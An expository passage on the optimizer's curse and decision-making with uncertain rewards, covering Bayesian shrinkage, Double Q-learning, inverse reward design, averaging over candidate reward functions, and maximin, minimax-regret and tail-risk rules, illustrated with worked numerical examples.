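A planner can be disappointed even when she considers only one option. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes the overvaluation that results when someone accepts a prospect because its estimate exceeds a threshold. Suppose a project is truly worth 5, the noise in its estimate has a standard deviation of 2, and a funder accepts anything with an estimate above 6. The funder accepts the project about 31% of the time, and in those cases the estimate averages 7.3. Marks considers this the most general of three related curses. The winner's curse requires rival bidders in an auction, and the optimizer's curse requires several options.

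Genetics has the same problem, because researchers usually report a link between a gene and a disease only if it passes a strict test of statistical significance. Xu, Craiu and Sun (2011) note in *Bayesian methods to overcome the winner's curse in genetic studies* that the reported effects are often grossly inflated compared with those in follow-up samples. They correct for this with a prior that gives some probability to zero effect.

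A planner who has to use a threshold can build the shrinkage into it. Suppose the town's existing bus service is known to be worth 7, and new plans have the same prior as before. A plan should replace the buses only if its posterior mean is above 7, which requires a raw estimate above 7.2 if the standard error is 1 and above 15 if it is 6. If the buses are worth 8, the threshold for a standard error of 6 rises to 20.

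Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, draws the same lesson for firms. If a random innovation would be worse than the status quo and valuations are noisy, a manager should reject any innovation that doesn't look substantially better than current practice. More successful firms should set a higher threshold. Managers who reject proposals with good figures may therefore be maximising profit, even if they look timid to outsiders.

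### Where the prior comes from

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, accepts that the Bayesian correction works if the planner has the right distributions, but asks how the planner would get them.

She may not need exact values for the prior's mean and standard deviation. With a prior standard deviation of 3, the ferry ranks above the bridge for any prior mean below about 8.1. With a prior mean of 5, it ranks higher for any standard deviation below about 6.8. If she is confident that the true values fall within those limits, she can choose the ferry without settling on an exact prior.

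The guarantee of zero disappointment is more fragile. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that it fails if the prior differs from the real distribution of values. Suppose transport plans are really worth 2 on average, but the planner's prior assumes an average of 5. Her posterior means are then too high by 2.4 for plans with a standard error of 6 but only by 0.3 for plans with a standard error of 1, so an optimistic prior favours the plans she has studied least.

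When there are many comparable options, the planner can estimate the prior from the estimates themselves. This is hierarchical estimation, which Smith and Winkler also recommend. The variance among the estimates is, on average, the variance of the true rewards plus the variance of the noise. Suppose the estimates for twenty plans have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 5, and each estimate has a standard error of 4. The true rewards then have a variance of about 25 − 16 = 9, so $w$ is 9/25 = 0.36, and an estimate of 14 shrinks to about 8.9.

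With only three or four plans, the estimated variance could be badly wrong and may even be negative. The method also assumes that the planner had no reason beforehand to expect more from one plan than another. If a plan is unlike the others on the list, its estimate is still corrected using the average of a group it may not belong to.

*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) addresses part of this problem for organisations that run many experiments and adopt the changes that look best. Its prior has one scale shared by all experiments and a local factor for each, so the estimate for an experiment with an unusually large effect need not shrink as much as the others. However, someone still has to choose the prior for the local factors.

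Another approach is to use a default prior. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) warns that too little shrinkage leads researchers to report effects that later studies fail to reproduce, and that too much is also a danger. Scaling the prior to the standard error works for reporting a single result but is less useful for choosing between options. If the prior is normal and centred on zero, and its standard deviation is always the same multiple of the standard error, then $w$ is the same for every estimate and shrinkage doesn't change their ranking. The bridge would still rank above the ferry, however noisy the bridge's estimate was.

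Ben-Haim prefers to do without a prior. The planner states the lowest value she would accept, then picks the plan whose estimate exceeds it by the largest number of standard errors. If she needs at least 6, the bridge's estimate can be one standard error too high and the ferry's can be three, so she picks the ferry. If she needs more than 8.4, she picks the bridge. Her choice depends on the requirement, which may be as hard to justify as a prior.

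None of these methods detects misspecification, because a standard error measures only noise. The planner can roughly allow for omissions, such as the ferry's harm to a fishery, by adding variance. If she thinks omissions could make either study's estimate too high or too low, with a standard deviation of 4, the ferry's corrected estimate falls to 6.4 and the bridge's to 6.0, so the ferry's lead nearly disappears. Adding variance won't help with omissions that mostly make the plans look better than they are.

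### An argument about charities

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, has used shrinkage to argue against ranking charities by explicit estimates of their expected value. Muehlhauser imagines him being sceptical of a complex analysis that assigns astronomical value to reducing existential risks from artificial intelligence. Such an estimate depends on many guesses, so its standard error may be about as large as the estimate itself.

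When an estimate's standard error grows with its size, a larger estimate can lead to a smaller posterior mean. Take a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an estimate $x$ whose standard error is also $x$. The posterior mean is $x/(1+x^2)$, so an estimate of 1 shrinks to 0.5, an estimate of 10 to about 0.1, and an estimate of 100 to about 0.01. A donor who accepts this prior should prefer a well-studied charity with a modest estimate to a poorly studied one with a very large estimate.

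Readers of Muehlhauser's article doubted that its argument could settle such a case. One asked whether an executive who trusts her prior judgement does better than an analyst who trusts formal estimates, and objected that giving every option the same prior guarantees that the analyst wins. The executive would win if the true values varied widely and the formal estimates were always zero. Another reader noted that the article's solution suits estimates with equal variance, whereas Karnofsky has to compare moderate, precise estimates with enormous, imprecise ones.

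Much of the disagreement is about the shape of the prior. Under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a true value of 100 is practically impossible, so a rough estimate could never make it credible. Suppose instead that charities differ by multiples, so that the logarithms of their values are normal. If true values have a standard deviation of half a power of ten, and estimates have an error of one power of ten, $w$ is 0.2 on the logarithmic scale. An estimate that a charity is 100 times as good as a typical one then shrinks to a median of about 2.5 times, and an estimate of 10,000 times shrinks to about 6.3, so the larger estimate still ranks higher.

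So shrinkage supports heavily discounting uncertain estimates under either prior, but it supports preferring smaller claims only under the first. Donors could get some evidence on which prior is better by checking how past estimates turned out. Meanwhile, the discount is important for planning. titotal's *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026) simulated a charity ranking and found a sizeable overestimate of the top charity, especially when the estimates were very uncertain.

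### Choices that depend on later choices

In *The optimizer's curse* (July 2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman argues that a naive estimate of what the optimizer's decisions will achieve is too high, but that the decisions themselves are not bad. This is correct when the options are equally noisy.

When they are not, the decision can also suffer. A reader of Muehlhauser's article describes ten boxes of gold coins, each with a number written on it. One box holds 50 coins, and its number is exact. The other nine hold 45 each, but their numbers can be wrong by up to 20 in either direction. At least one of the nine shows a number above 50 about 94% of the time, so someone who takes the box with the highest number nearly always gets 45 coins instead of 50.

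Gelman's own example is a decision tree in which the decision-maker lands by chance in one of several situations and then chooses between two options. Suppose a clinic is valuing a programme for a hundred types of patient, with two treatments available for each type. The two treatments are equally good, and the estimates of their benefits have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the clinic values each type by the higher of its two estimates, it overestimates the benefit by 0.56 on average. Averaging over the hundred types doesn't remove this error, because the average for a large group of types is nearly always too high. Choosing the wrong treatment is impossible here because the two are equally good, but the overestimate may lead the clinic to launch a programme that costs more than it is worth.

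Erwann Rogard, Hao Lu and Gelman tested two remedies in 2007, hierarchical Bayesian estimation and the parametric bootstrap. In the bootstrap, the analyst simulates new data from the fitted model, repeats the choices on those data, and measures how much choosing inflates the result. The analyst can then subtract that amount from the original valuation.

In reinforcement learning, the tree can have thousands of levels. A common method called Q-learning stores an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run value of each action $a$ in each state $s$. After the agent receives a reward $r$ and reaches state $s'$, the method moves $Q(s,a)$ towards

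$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

Using the highest estimate as the value of the next choice gives a figure that is too high on average if the estimates are noisy, an error called maximisation bias. This error carries over into the estimate for the previous state, and then into those for earlier states. If taking the maximum adds $c$ at every step, the total overestimate can build up to $\gamma c/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. When $\gamma$ is 0.95, that is 19 times $c$.

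Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when this would make learning fail. In their model, the noise in each estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. If $n$ actions are equally good, the highest estimate is too high by

$$c=\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

on average. With five actions and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, $c$ is 0.2.

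Suppose the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal. To find its way there, it needs estimates that rise as the goal gets closer. The action that reaches the goal is worth 1, and the action one step earlier should be worth $\gamma$. The overestimate raises the earlier action's value to $1.2\gamma$. When $\gamma$ is above 0.83, this is more than 1, and the agent values being a step away more than arriving. Longer routes require much more accurate estimates, because discounting leaves only small differences between neighbouring states. For a route of 60 steps with five available actions, Thrun and Schwartz calculate that $\varepsilon$ must be below 0.0094.

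Thrun and Schwartz also trained a simulated robot to steer around an obstacle. With the best of the six approximation methods they tried, learning failed completely once $\gamma$ reached 0.98. One of the weaker methods often overestimated values by more than 10, although no true value could be above 1. They expected less trouble in games, where there are often only a few good moves and the best one stands out.

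### Choosing with one sample and valuing with another

In *Double Q-learning* (2010), Hado van Hasselt proposed a correction that needs no prior. The double estimator splits the data for each option into two halves, A and B. The agent uses half A to pick the option that looks best and half B to estimate that option's value. Overestimates in half A may affect the pick but not the estimate from half B, which is unbiased for the option picked.

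Suppose two options are worth 2 and 0, and using all the data gives each estimate a standard error of 1. If the agent chooses with all the data, its true reward averages 1.84, while the top estimate averages 2.05. If it instead chooses with half A of the data and values its choice with half B, the standard errors rise to 1.41 and it picks the wrong option more often. Its true reward and its estimate then both average 1.68. Splitting the data removes the average overestimate of 0.21 but lowers the true reward by 0.16. The agent could avoid this loss by making the final choice with all the data, but half B would then give a biased estimate of that choice's value.

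The double estimator also underestimates the best available option, in this example by 0.32, whereas the ordinary maximum overestimates it by only 0.05. The underestimate disappears when all the options are equally good, which is when the ordinary maximum does worst. Van Hasselt (2013) proves that the downward bias of such sample-splitting methods can be larger than the upward bias they are meant to correct. He also cites proofs that no estimator of the best option's value is unbiased for every set of normally distributed options. In one test of a classifier with a true error rate of 50%, taking the best result among several settings gave an estimate of 41.7%, and a sample-splitting method gave 54.2%.

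Double Q-learning keeps two tables of estimates and uses each to value the actions that the other picks. Van Hasselt tested it on roulette, with 170 possible one-dollar bets and the option to walk away. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average, so walking away is best. With a discount factor of 0.95, ordinary Q-learning still valued every bet at more than 22 dollars after 100,000 rounds of updates. A different schedule of step sizes brought this down to just under 10 dollars. Double Q-learning got close to the correct values much faster.

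In a small maze with random rewards, Double Q-learning found much better routes than Q-learning, although its estimate of the starting state's value was hardly more accurate. *ADDQ* (2025) gives a reason why choices can improve even when accuracy barely does. Adding the same amount to every action's estimate doesn't change which action looks best, so overestimation does harm only where it differs between actions. In roulette, the estimates for the bets were nearly identical, and the harm came from the gap between them and the estimate for the safe option of walking away. The method in *ADDQ* therefore learns where to use the ordinary Q-learning update and where to use the Double Q-learning update.

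Keeping the two estimators separate is harder when they are large neural networks. The popular method Double DQN trains only one network and uses an older copy of it as the second estimator. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) point out that the copy shares many of the original's errors, so overestimation persists. They trained two sets of estimates on different batches of experience and used each set to value the actions the other ranked highest. Across 57 Atari games, their method overestimated less than Double DQN and scored higher on 47. But the two sets still shared most of one network, and the researchers also changed how often it was updated, so the scores alone don't show how much of the gain came from reducing the bias.

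Some programs use the lower of the double estimate and the ordinary maximum. *Action Candidate Driven Clipped Double Q-learning for Discrete and Continuous Action Tasks* (2022) warns that this can worsen the underestimation, since the result is never higher than the double estimate, which is already too low on average.

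## Averaging over candidate reward functions

Shrinkage corrects for noise, but it can't restore a harm that every estimate left out. A planner who suspects an omission can write down several functions that might be the true reward, give each a probability $p_i$, and choose the option with the highest average:

$$\bar R(a)=\sum_i p_i\,R_i(a)$$

In the four-plan table, plan B averages 0.6 × 7 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.8. Plan D averages 5.6, plan C 5.2 and plan A 4. The planner therefore picks B instead of the plug-in rule's choice, C.

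Which plan has the highest average depends on how likely R3 is. If R1 stays twice as likely as R2, plan C is best when R3's probability is below about 7%, plan B between 7% and 25%, plan D between 25% and 50%, and plan A above 50%. A planner who never thinks of R3 in effect gives it a probability of zero, so she picks C, as the plug-in rule does.

### Why only the mean matters in a one-off choice

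Suppose act $A$ leads to outcome $o$ with probability $P_A(o)$. Averaging over both the outcomes and the candidate functions gives

$$\sum_i p_i\sum_o P_A(o)\,R_i(o)=\sum_o P_A(o)\Bigl[\sum_i p_i\,R_i(o)\Bigr]=\sum_o P_A(o)\,\bar R(o)$$

The last expression is ordinary expected utility with the mean reward $\bar R$ as the utility function. The planner can therefore replace her list of candidates with their mean and make the same choices. She is indifferent between a plan she is certain is worth 5 and one she considers equally likely to be worth 105 or −95.

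The argument also applies to policies that run for many steps, because a policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards. But it holds only if the agent learns nothing about the true reward along the way.

Averaging also requires the candidates' probabilities to be the same whatever the outcome. *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* (Houlding, 2008) describes a customer choosing between two cake shops. One sells only chocolate cake. The other sells either carrot or sponge cake, and its owner may be good at guessing which his customers will prefer that day. Suppose chocolate is worth 7 to her. One of the other two is worth 10 and the other 2, but she doesn't know which is which, so each has a mean of 6. If the owner picks at random, his shop is worth 6 and she should have chocolate. If he picks her favourite 80% of the time, his shop is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, and she should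 go there. To choose correctly, she has to value each cake using the probabilities she would have after seeing it on sale.

### Uncertain tastes

Economists first applied this idea to people who are unsure of their own preferences. *Adaptive Utility* (Cyert and DeGroot, 1979) gives the utility function an unknown parameter that a person learns about from experience. Houlding's example is a shopper who has eaten many apples but never a banana. She can still work out how much she expects to like the banana by looking at it, smelling it and asking her friends.

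For a single lunch, averaging over the candidate reward functions is the same as maximizing ordinary expected utility with the average reward function. Over many lunches the two can differ, because what she learns from eating a banana today helps her choose tomorrow. In *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, Cyert and DeGroot (1987) call such early exploration an investment whose return is information.

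Houlding describes a test of this idea by Erdem and Keane, who studied three years of detergent purchases by 3,000 American households. A model in which shoppers tried brands partly to learn about them fit the data slightly better than one in which they bought whatever looked best at the time. Cyert and DeGroot thought that adaptive utility could explain the Allais paradox. Houlding disagrees, because this would require people to learn about their tastes merely from being offered two lotteries.

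An adviser needs probabilities for someone else's utility function. *Utilities as Random Variables* (Chajewska and Koller, 2000) estimates them from a database of other people's answers. Its example is prenatal testing for Down's syndrome, where the available tests raise the risk of miscarriage. Five attributes, such as the type of test and the chance of a future pregnancy, give 108 outcomes, or 66 without the very unlikely ones. Interviewers covered about ten outcomes an hour, so covering those 66 would take more than six hours. Practitioners also told Chajewska and Koller that inconsistent answers became much more common after the first few questions.

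Their model divides the population into groups with similar values. Within a group, a person's utility function is a sum of parts that each depend on only a few attributes. The weights on these parts, $w$, follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. If a group member gives answers $u$ with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, her most probable weights are those that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert Aw-u\rVert^2+\frac12\,(w-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(w-\mu)$$

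where $Aw$ is the list of utilities that the weights imply. The left-hand term penalises weights that fit her answers badly, and the other penalises weights that are unusual for her group. This is shrinkage applied to a whole utility function. The minimising weights are also the posterior mean, which is what an adviser needs for a one-off choice. But a patient whose values are unlike any in the database will get advice that suits other people better.

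### Treating a written reward as evidence

A robot usually has no database of utility functions, only the single reward function that its designer wrote. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that the robot should treat this function as evidence of what the designer wants. In the paper's example, an engineer builds a robot that has to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where possible. She tests it on dirt and grass and never thinks of lava. Her reward function therefore assigns no sensible reward to lava, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive into it.

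Inverse reward design has four steps:

1. The robot identifies the training environment that the designer had in mind when she wrote the proxy.
2. It assumes that she tended to write proxies that lead to good behaviour there. If the true reward is $r$, she writes proxy $\tilde r$ with a probability proportional to $\exp(\beta V_r(\tilde r))$. Here $V_r(\tilde r)$ is the average return, measured by $r$, of a robot that pursues $\tilde r$ in the training environment. The number $\beta$ represents her skill, and at $\beta=0$ she writes proxies at random.
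3. It applies Bayes' rule to get a posterior probability for each candidate:

$$P(r\mid\tilde r)\;\propto\;P(r)\,\frac{\exp(\beta V_r(\tilde r))}{\sum_{r'}\exp(\beta V_r(r'))}$$

   The sum runs over all the proxies she could have written.

4. It plans in its new environment using this posterior.

Suppose the training map has a long route over dirt, a short route over grass, and no lava. Three candidates for the true reward are equally likely beforehand: one penalises only grass, one penalises grass and lava, and one penalises only lava. The dirt route is 2 points better than the grass route if the true reward penalises grass and 2 points worse if it doesn't. The designer had two possible proxies, one that sends the robot over dirt and one that sends it over grass, and she chose the first. With $\beta=1$, she would make this choice with probability $e^2/(e^2+1)=0.88$ if the true reward penalises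 grass and 0.12 otherwise. The posterior is therefore 47% for "only grass", 47% for "grass and lava" and 6% for "only lava".

The proxy is evidence about grass but not about lava, because the training map contained no lava. So "only grass" and "grass and lava" remain equally likely. Suppose the robot finds a shortcut across lava, which gains 1 point if lava is harmless and loses 3 if it isn't. Crossing is worth 0.47 × 1 − 0.53 × 3 = −1.1 points on average, so the robot goes around the lava.

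This result depended largely on the prior, because two of the three candidates penalised lava. If the prior made lava as likely to be good as bad, the mean reward for lava would be zero, and a robot that averaged would take the shortcut to save time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised that averaging does not account for how uncertain the reward is. Their robots instead planned for the worst of several reward functions drawn from the posterior.

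The sum in step 3 is hard to compute, because each possible proxy requires solving a separate planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. In the first, they used a sample of alternative proxies. In the second, they computed how a robot would behave in training if it followed the proxy, treated that behaviour as $\beta$ expert demonstrations, and applied inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour.

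They tested both in Lavaland, a simulated grid. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. The researchers recorded how often a robot entered a lava square in three versions of the task:

- In the simplest, the robot had an indicator for every terrain, including lava, but the designer had given no thought to lava's weight.
- In another, it had two sensors that always agreed in training. In the tests, lava looked like grass to one and like the target to the other.
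- In the hardest, it had no indicator for lava, only 50 measurements of each square. The proxy was worth 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass.

Robots that used inverse reward design avoided lava far better than robots that took the proxy literally. In the hardest version of the test, the robots that used inverse reward design did about as well as in the simpler ones when the proxy used the raw measurements. Both kinds of robot did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robots did worse because the classifier could label lava as the target. The inference was harder for robots that used inverse reward design, because the labels are not a linear function of the measurements. These robots had to find a linear reward that matched the behaviour in training and also estimate its uncertainty. The experiments used a simulated designer,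 and the robots planned for the worst case, so the results support treating a proxy as evidence more than they support averaging.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method to a designer who writes a separate reward function for each of several environments. The robot treats each one as another observation of the same true reward. Suppose Alice also writes a reward function that sends the robot around the lava on a map with the lava shortcut. With the same numbers as before, the probability of "only grass" falls from 47% to about 20%. But this assumes that her mistakes in different environments are unrelated. If she overlooks the same harm every time, additional reward functions make the robot more confident but not more accurate.

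Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their model, which doesn't allow for systematic errors by the designer. The model also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If Lavaland described terrain only by its colour values, probably no weighted sum of them would come close to the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) drops the weighted-sum assumption and requires only that the robot has a prior and can approximate the posterior.

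### The problem of a common scale

Boutilier (2003) calls the average over candidate functions "expected expected utility" because it takes one expectation over outcomes and another over utility functions. He warns that the resulting decisions depend on how the functions are represented. For example, doubling a utility function's values doesn't change the preferences it describes, but it doubles the function's influence on the average.

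If the planner doubles every value in the R2 column, plan D averages 7.4 and plan B averages 7.3, so D replaces B as the best plan. Doubling R2 has the same effect on the decision as doubling its probability relative to the others. Adding a constant to R2 would not change the ranking, because it would raise every plan's average equally.

Boutilier's solution, as Houlding describes it, applies when every candidate has the same best and worst outcomes. The planner gives these outcomes the same two values under every candidate, which fixes the units. The four plans don't meet this condition, since C is the best under R1 and the worst under R3. Houlding objects that many real uncertainties involve such reversals, as when the shopper doesn't know whether she prefers apples or bananas. Even when the best and worst outcomes match, a person may think the gap between them is larger under one candidate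 than under another.

Houlding instead sets the units by asking about imaginary gambles. For example, the shopper is asked whether she would rather have a banana in the case where she loves bananas, or a gamble on having an apple in the case where she loves apples. She can never play such a gamble, because she can't choose her own tastes, but she may still have a preference about it. When the candidates are the values of different people, it is harder to see whose preferences would settle the question.

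A common unit is easier to find when the candidates are variations on one formula. If R1, R2 and R3 all assign 1 point to an hour saved on the road, the planner has a reason not to double R2, because R2 would then assign 2 points to the same hour.

Philosophers face the same problem when someone is unsure which moral theory is right. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend averaging over theories. For theories that have no common unit, they favour rescaling each so that its values have the same variance. Ted Lockhart had earlier proposed giving every theory the same range, so that as much is at stake under each. Both methods can be applied to the four-plan table, treating the four plans as equally important when calculating the variance:

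| | Original units | R2 doubled | Equal ranges | Equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 4.0 | 5.2 | 0.10 | −0.96 |
| Plan B | **5.8** | 7.3 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Plan C | 5.2 | 6.4 | **0.60** | **0.46** |
| Plan D | 5.6 | **7.4** | 0.59 | 0.30 |

Both methods choose plan C, the plan that might cause serious harm. R3 has by far the widest spread of values because it gives C a value of −20, and rescaling shrinks that spread to match the others. This is right if R3's numbers are large only because it uses small units, but wrong if the harm really is that bad. The planner can't determine which is the case from the table alone.

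Critics of Lockhart's proposal, including the philosopher Andrew Sepielli, have objected that it makes how much a difference under one theory counts against a difference under another depend on which options are available. Suppose the planner adds a plan E worth 0 under R1, 4 under R2 and −20 under R3. No candidate ranks E above C, so nobody would choose it. But E widens R1's range from 6 to 10, so differences between plans under R1 count for less. After the candidates are rescaled to equal ranges, plan D averages 0.75 and plan C 0.60, so adding E has changed the decision.

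The planner could avoid this by measuring the range or variance over every possible outcome instead of over the available plans. She would then have to decide which outcomes count as possible and how much weight to give each. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* points out that this also introduces a vast number of distinctions that don't affect the choice. If one action leads to a known world and another to a lottery over many worlds, only two numbers from each candidate reward function matter to the choice, the value of the known world and the average value of the lottery.

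### Whether expected utility theory is enough

On one view, an approximate reward function needs no special theory, because the agent can average over its uncertainty about the reward just as it does over its uncertainty about the weather. This is correct if the prior is sound, the true reward function is among the candidates, and the candidates share a scale. Under these conditions, no other rule gives a higher expected reward by the agent's own probabilities, and the expected disappointment is zero, as it was for shrinkage.

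An agent that uses a single estimate gets these benefits only if the estimate is the mean. R1 is the most likely function in the table, but not the mean. A planner that relies on R1 chooses plan C, which scores 0.6 points lower on average than plan B.

Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, defends averaging against the charge that it pushes agents to extremes. "Goodharting" here means pursuing a proxy at the expense of what matters. In his example, a robot moves along a row of three squares, one step at a time. It assigns a probability of 50.1% to a reward function that gives 1 for each turn on the left square and 49.9% to one that gives 1 for each turn on the right, and it can't learn which is correct. Going left and staying there forever yields the highest average reward, although the odds are almost even.

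Armstrong argues that committing to the likelier square can be preferable, even though it looks reckless. Suppose someone wants the robot on the right and doesn't yet know which reward it will find more likely. If the robot commits, she has a 50% chance of getting what she wants on every turn. If it goes back and forth, it spends only one turn in four on the right, because half its turns are in the middle.

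Averaging can lead a robot to choose a compromise when one is available. Armstrong adds a square that scores 0.7 under the left-hand reward and 0.5 under the right-hand one. A robot that optimises only the more likely reward still stays on the left square, which scores 0.50 on average. A robot that optimises the average of the two rewards moves to the new square, which scores 0.60.

Armstrong thinks people fear extreme behaviour partly because what they value has diminishing returns. A world with twice as much friendship and no fun would be worse than one with both. He shows that if the reward on each square falls slightly the more turns the robot has spent there, the best policy keeps returning to both squares, as long as the robot gives each a positive probability. In his example, the reward after $n$ turns on a square is $1/(\ln n+1)$.

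However, the robot may take a long time to switch. If it gives the left-hand reward a probability of 90%, it must spend about 3,000 turns on the left before another turn there is worth less on average than a first turn on the right. A reader of *When Goodharting is optimal* also worried that it would be hard to infer how quickly returns diminish, and that candidates with slowly diminishing returns would dominate the average.

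Some rewards are also much easier to increase than others. A candidate with a 1% probability and a maximum of 10,000 points contributes up to 100 to the average, while one with a 90% probability and a maximum of 10 points contributes at most 9. Armstrong proposes normalising the candidates, and he expects the standard methods to introduce only small distortions. However, normalising led to the most dangerous plan in the four-plan table, which suggests that the distortions can be large.

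Armstrong thinks the hardest part is ensuring that the true reward is on the list of candidates and has a fair probability. Many priors favour simple functions. If a prior halves a function's probability for every extra bit needed to write it down, a true reward that needs 20 more bits than a crude proxy starts out about a million times less likely. The agent would need a lot of evidence to overcome that.

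If the true reward function isn't among the candidates, more evidence may not help. Bhatia, Bartlett and colleagues (2021), in *Agnostic learning with unknown utilities*, study a learner that must choose from a limited set of decision rules, none of which is right in every case. Suppose a car's vision system can use one of two rules. One misreads stop signs and the other misreads postboxes, and each object makes up a third of what the car sees. If the training data record only the correct label for each image, both rules are wrong a third of the time and look equally good. If misreading a stop sign lowers utility by 1 and misreading a postbox lowers it by 0.1, choosing the rule that misreads stop signs lowers utility by an extra 0.3 per image on average, however many labelled images the learner collects.

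Bhatia and colleagues prove that methods which work well when the assumed class of utility functions contains the true one can keep a constant loss of this kind when the class leaves it out. Asking people to compare two decisions about the same image doesn't solve the problem either, because the learner needs information about how mistakes on different images compare. They instead ask about $k$ images at once, for example whether it is better to get the stop sign right and the postbox wrong or the other way round. The loss due to not knowing the utilities then shrinks in proportion to $1/k$, without any assumption about the form of the utility function. But questions about many images are harder to answer, and the answers may be noisier or more biased.

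A planner can also set aside some probability for a reward function she hasn't thought of, though she then has to guess how her plans would score under it. If she reserves 10% and scales down the other probabilities to match, plan B's lead over plan D falls from 0.2 to 0.18. Plan D is then better than B if she expects it to score more than 1.8 points higher under the missing function. Plan C would have to score more than 5.4 points higher than B.

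## Worst-case, regret and tail-risk rules

Averaging over candidate reward functions requires a probability for each, and the planner may have little basis for choosing them. In the four-plan table, plan B has the highest average when R3 has a probability of 10%, but plan D overtakes it at 25%. If she can't tell which figure is more accurate, she may want a rule that depends less on the probabilities. The three best-known rules of this kind each pick a different plan.

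### Three rules for the four plans

Maximin ranks each option by the lowest score any function in the reward set gives it. The lowest scores are 4 for plan A, 1 for B, −20 for C and 2 for D, so maximin selects A. The rule requires only the reward set, not probabilities over the functions in it.

Minimax regret also does without probabilities. The planner works out how far each plan falls short of the best plan under each function, then picks the plan whose largest shortfall is smallest:

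| | Regret if R1 is true | Regret if R2 is true | Regret if R3 is true | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 6 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Plan B | 3 | 1 | 3 | **3** |
| Plan C | 0 | 2 | 24 | 24 |
| Plan D | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

She picks B, knowing that no other plan can turn out more than 3 points better. Regan and Boutilier write in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) that Leonard Savage suggested this rule but did not endorse it.

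Conditional value at risk uses probabilities but considers only the bad end of the distribution. Suppose the planner averages each plan's score over the worst 40% of probability. For plan D, that covers the 10% chance of scoring 2 and 30 percentage points of the chance of scoring 6:

$$\frac{0.1\times 2+0.3\times 6}{0.4}=5.0$$

Plans A and B get 4.0 and plan C gets −2.0, so she picks D. She would pick plan A for tails below 20%, plan D for tails between 20% and 80%, and plan B for tails above 80%. A tail of 100% gives the ordinary average, and in this table any tail of 10% or less gives the same answer as maximin.

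A similar measure, value at risk, is the highest score that a plan reaches with at least a given probability. At 60%, plan C has the highest value at risk, 10, because the measure does not reflect how bad the other 40% could be. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) prefer conditional value at risk partly for this reason.

None of these rules avoids the problem of putting the reward functions on a common scale. If the planner adds 10 to every score in the R3 column, the ranking by averages and the regrets stay the same, but the maximin option changes from A to D. If she halves every score in the R1 column, the minimax regret option changes from B to D.

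### Options nobody chooses and cases nobody can help

Suppose plan C's contractor withdraws. The planner wasn't going to choose C, but C was the best plan under R1, so the other plans' regrets in that column shrink. Plan A's largest regret is now 3, plan B's is still 3, and plan D's falls from 4 to 2. She therefore switches from B to D, although she has learned nothing about either plan.

Many decision theorists regard it as a serious fault of minimax regret that an option nobody would choose can change which of the others the rule ranks best. A defender can reply that regret measures what the planner gives up, and she gives up less when fewer plans are available. That reply makes sense for an official whom others will judge against the best plan she could have chosen, but it is less convincing for someone who cares only about the result.

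Maximin doesn't depend on unchosen options, but its choice can be determined by a reward function under which every plan does badly. Suppose the planner adds a fourth function, R4, with very low scores for all four plans: −50 for plan C, −51 for plans B and D, and −52 for plan A. Each plan's lowest score is now its score under R4, so maximin picks C. A difference of one or two points under R4 has outweighed the possible loss of 24 points under R3. Minimax regret still picks B, because no plan has a regret above 2 under R4. Regan and Boutilier favour regret because it penalises a policy under some reward function only if another policy would have done better under that same function.

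### A range of probabilities

A planner may know the probabilities only roughly. Suppose she thinks R3's probability is between 5% and 30%, and that R1 is twice as likely as R2. She can then rank the plans by their lowest average over that range. Under this version of maximin, she chooses plan D, which averages at least 4.8. Plan B can fall to 4.7, plan A always averages 4, and plan C can fall to −0.4.

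She could also discard a plan only if some other plan has a higher average for every probability in the range. This rule, called maximality, discards plan A and keeps the other three. Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024), in *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules under Severe Uncertainty*, point out that such rules can return anything from one option to all of them, which may not help someone with a long list to check. Their alternative returns at most $k$ options. One version considers how much better, on average, the best option left off a shortlist could be than the best option on it, under the least favourable probabilities, and picks the shortlist that makes this difference smallest.

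For $k=1$, their rule picks plan B. For $k=2$, it picks B and C, because adding C to B leaves a possible loss of at most 0.07, from not having D. This shortlist includes the most dangerous plan, so it is useful only if somebody examines both plans before choosing. The best shortlists of different lengths may have no options in common. In a five-option example from Nakharutai and colleagues, the best shortlist of one is the fourth option, and the best shortlist of two is the first and second.

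### Regret over a long run of decisions

Computing the largest regret is easy with four plans and three reward functions. Regan and Boutilier worked out how to do it for an agent that acts repeatedly and has a reward set containing infinitely many functions. They write each policy as its occupancy measure $f$, so that its return under a reward function $r$ is the weighted sum $r\cdot f$. The agent then solves

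$$\min_f\;\max_{r}\;\max_g\;\bigl(r\cdot g-r\cdot f\bigr)$$

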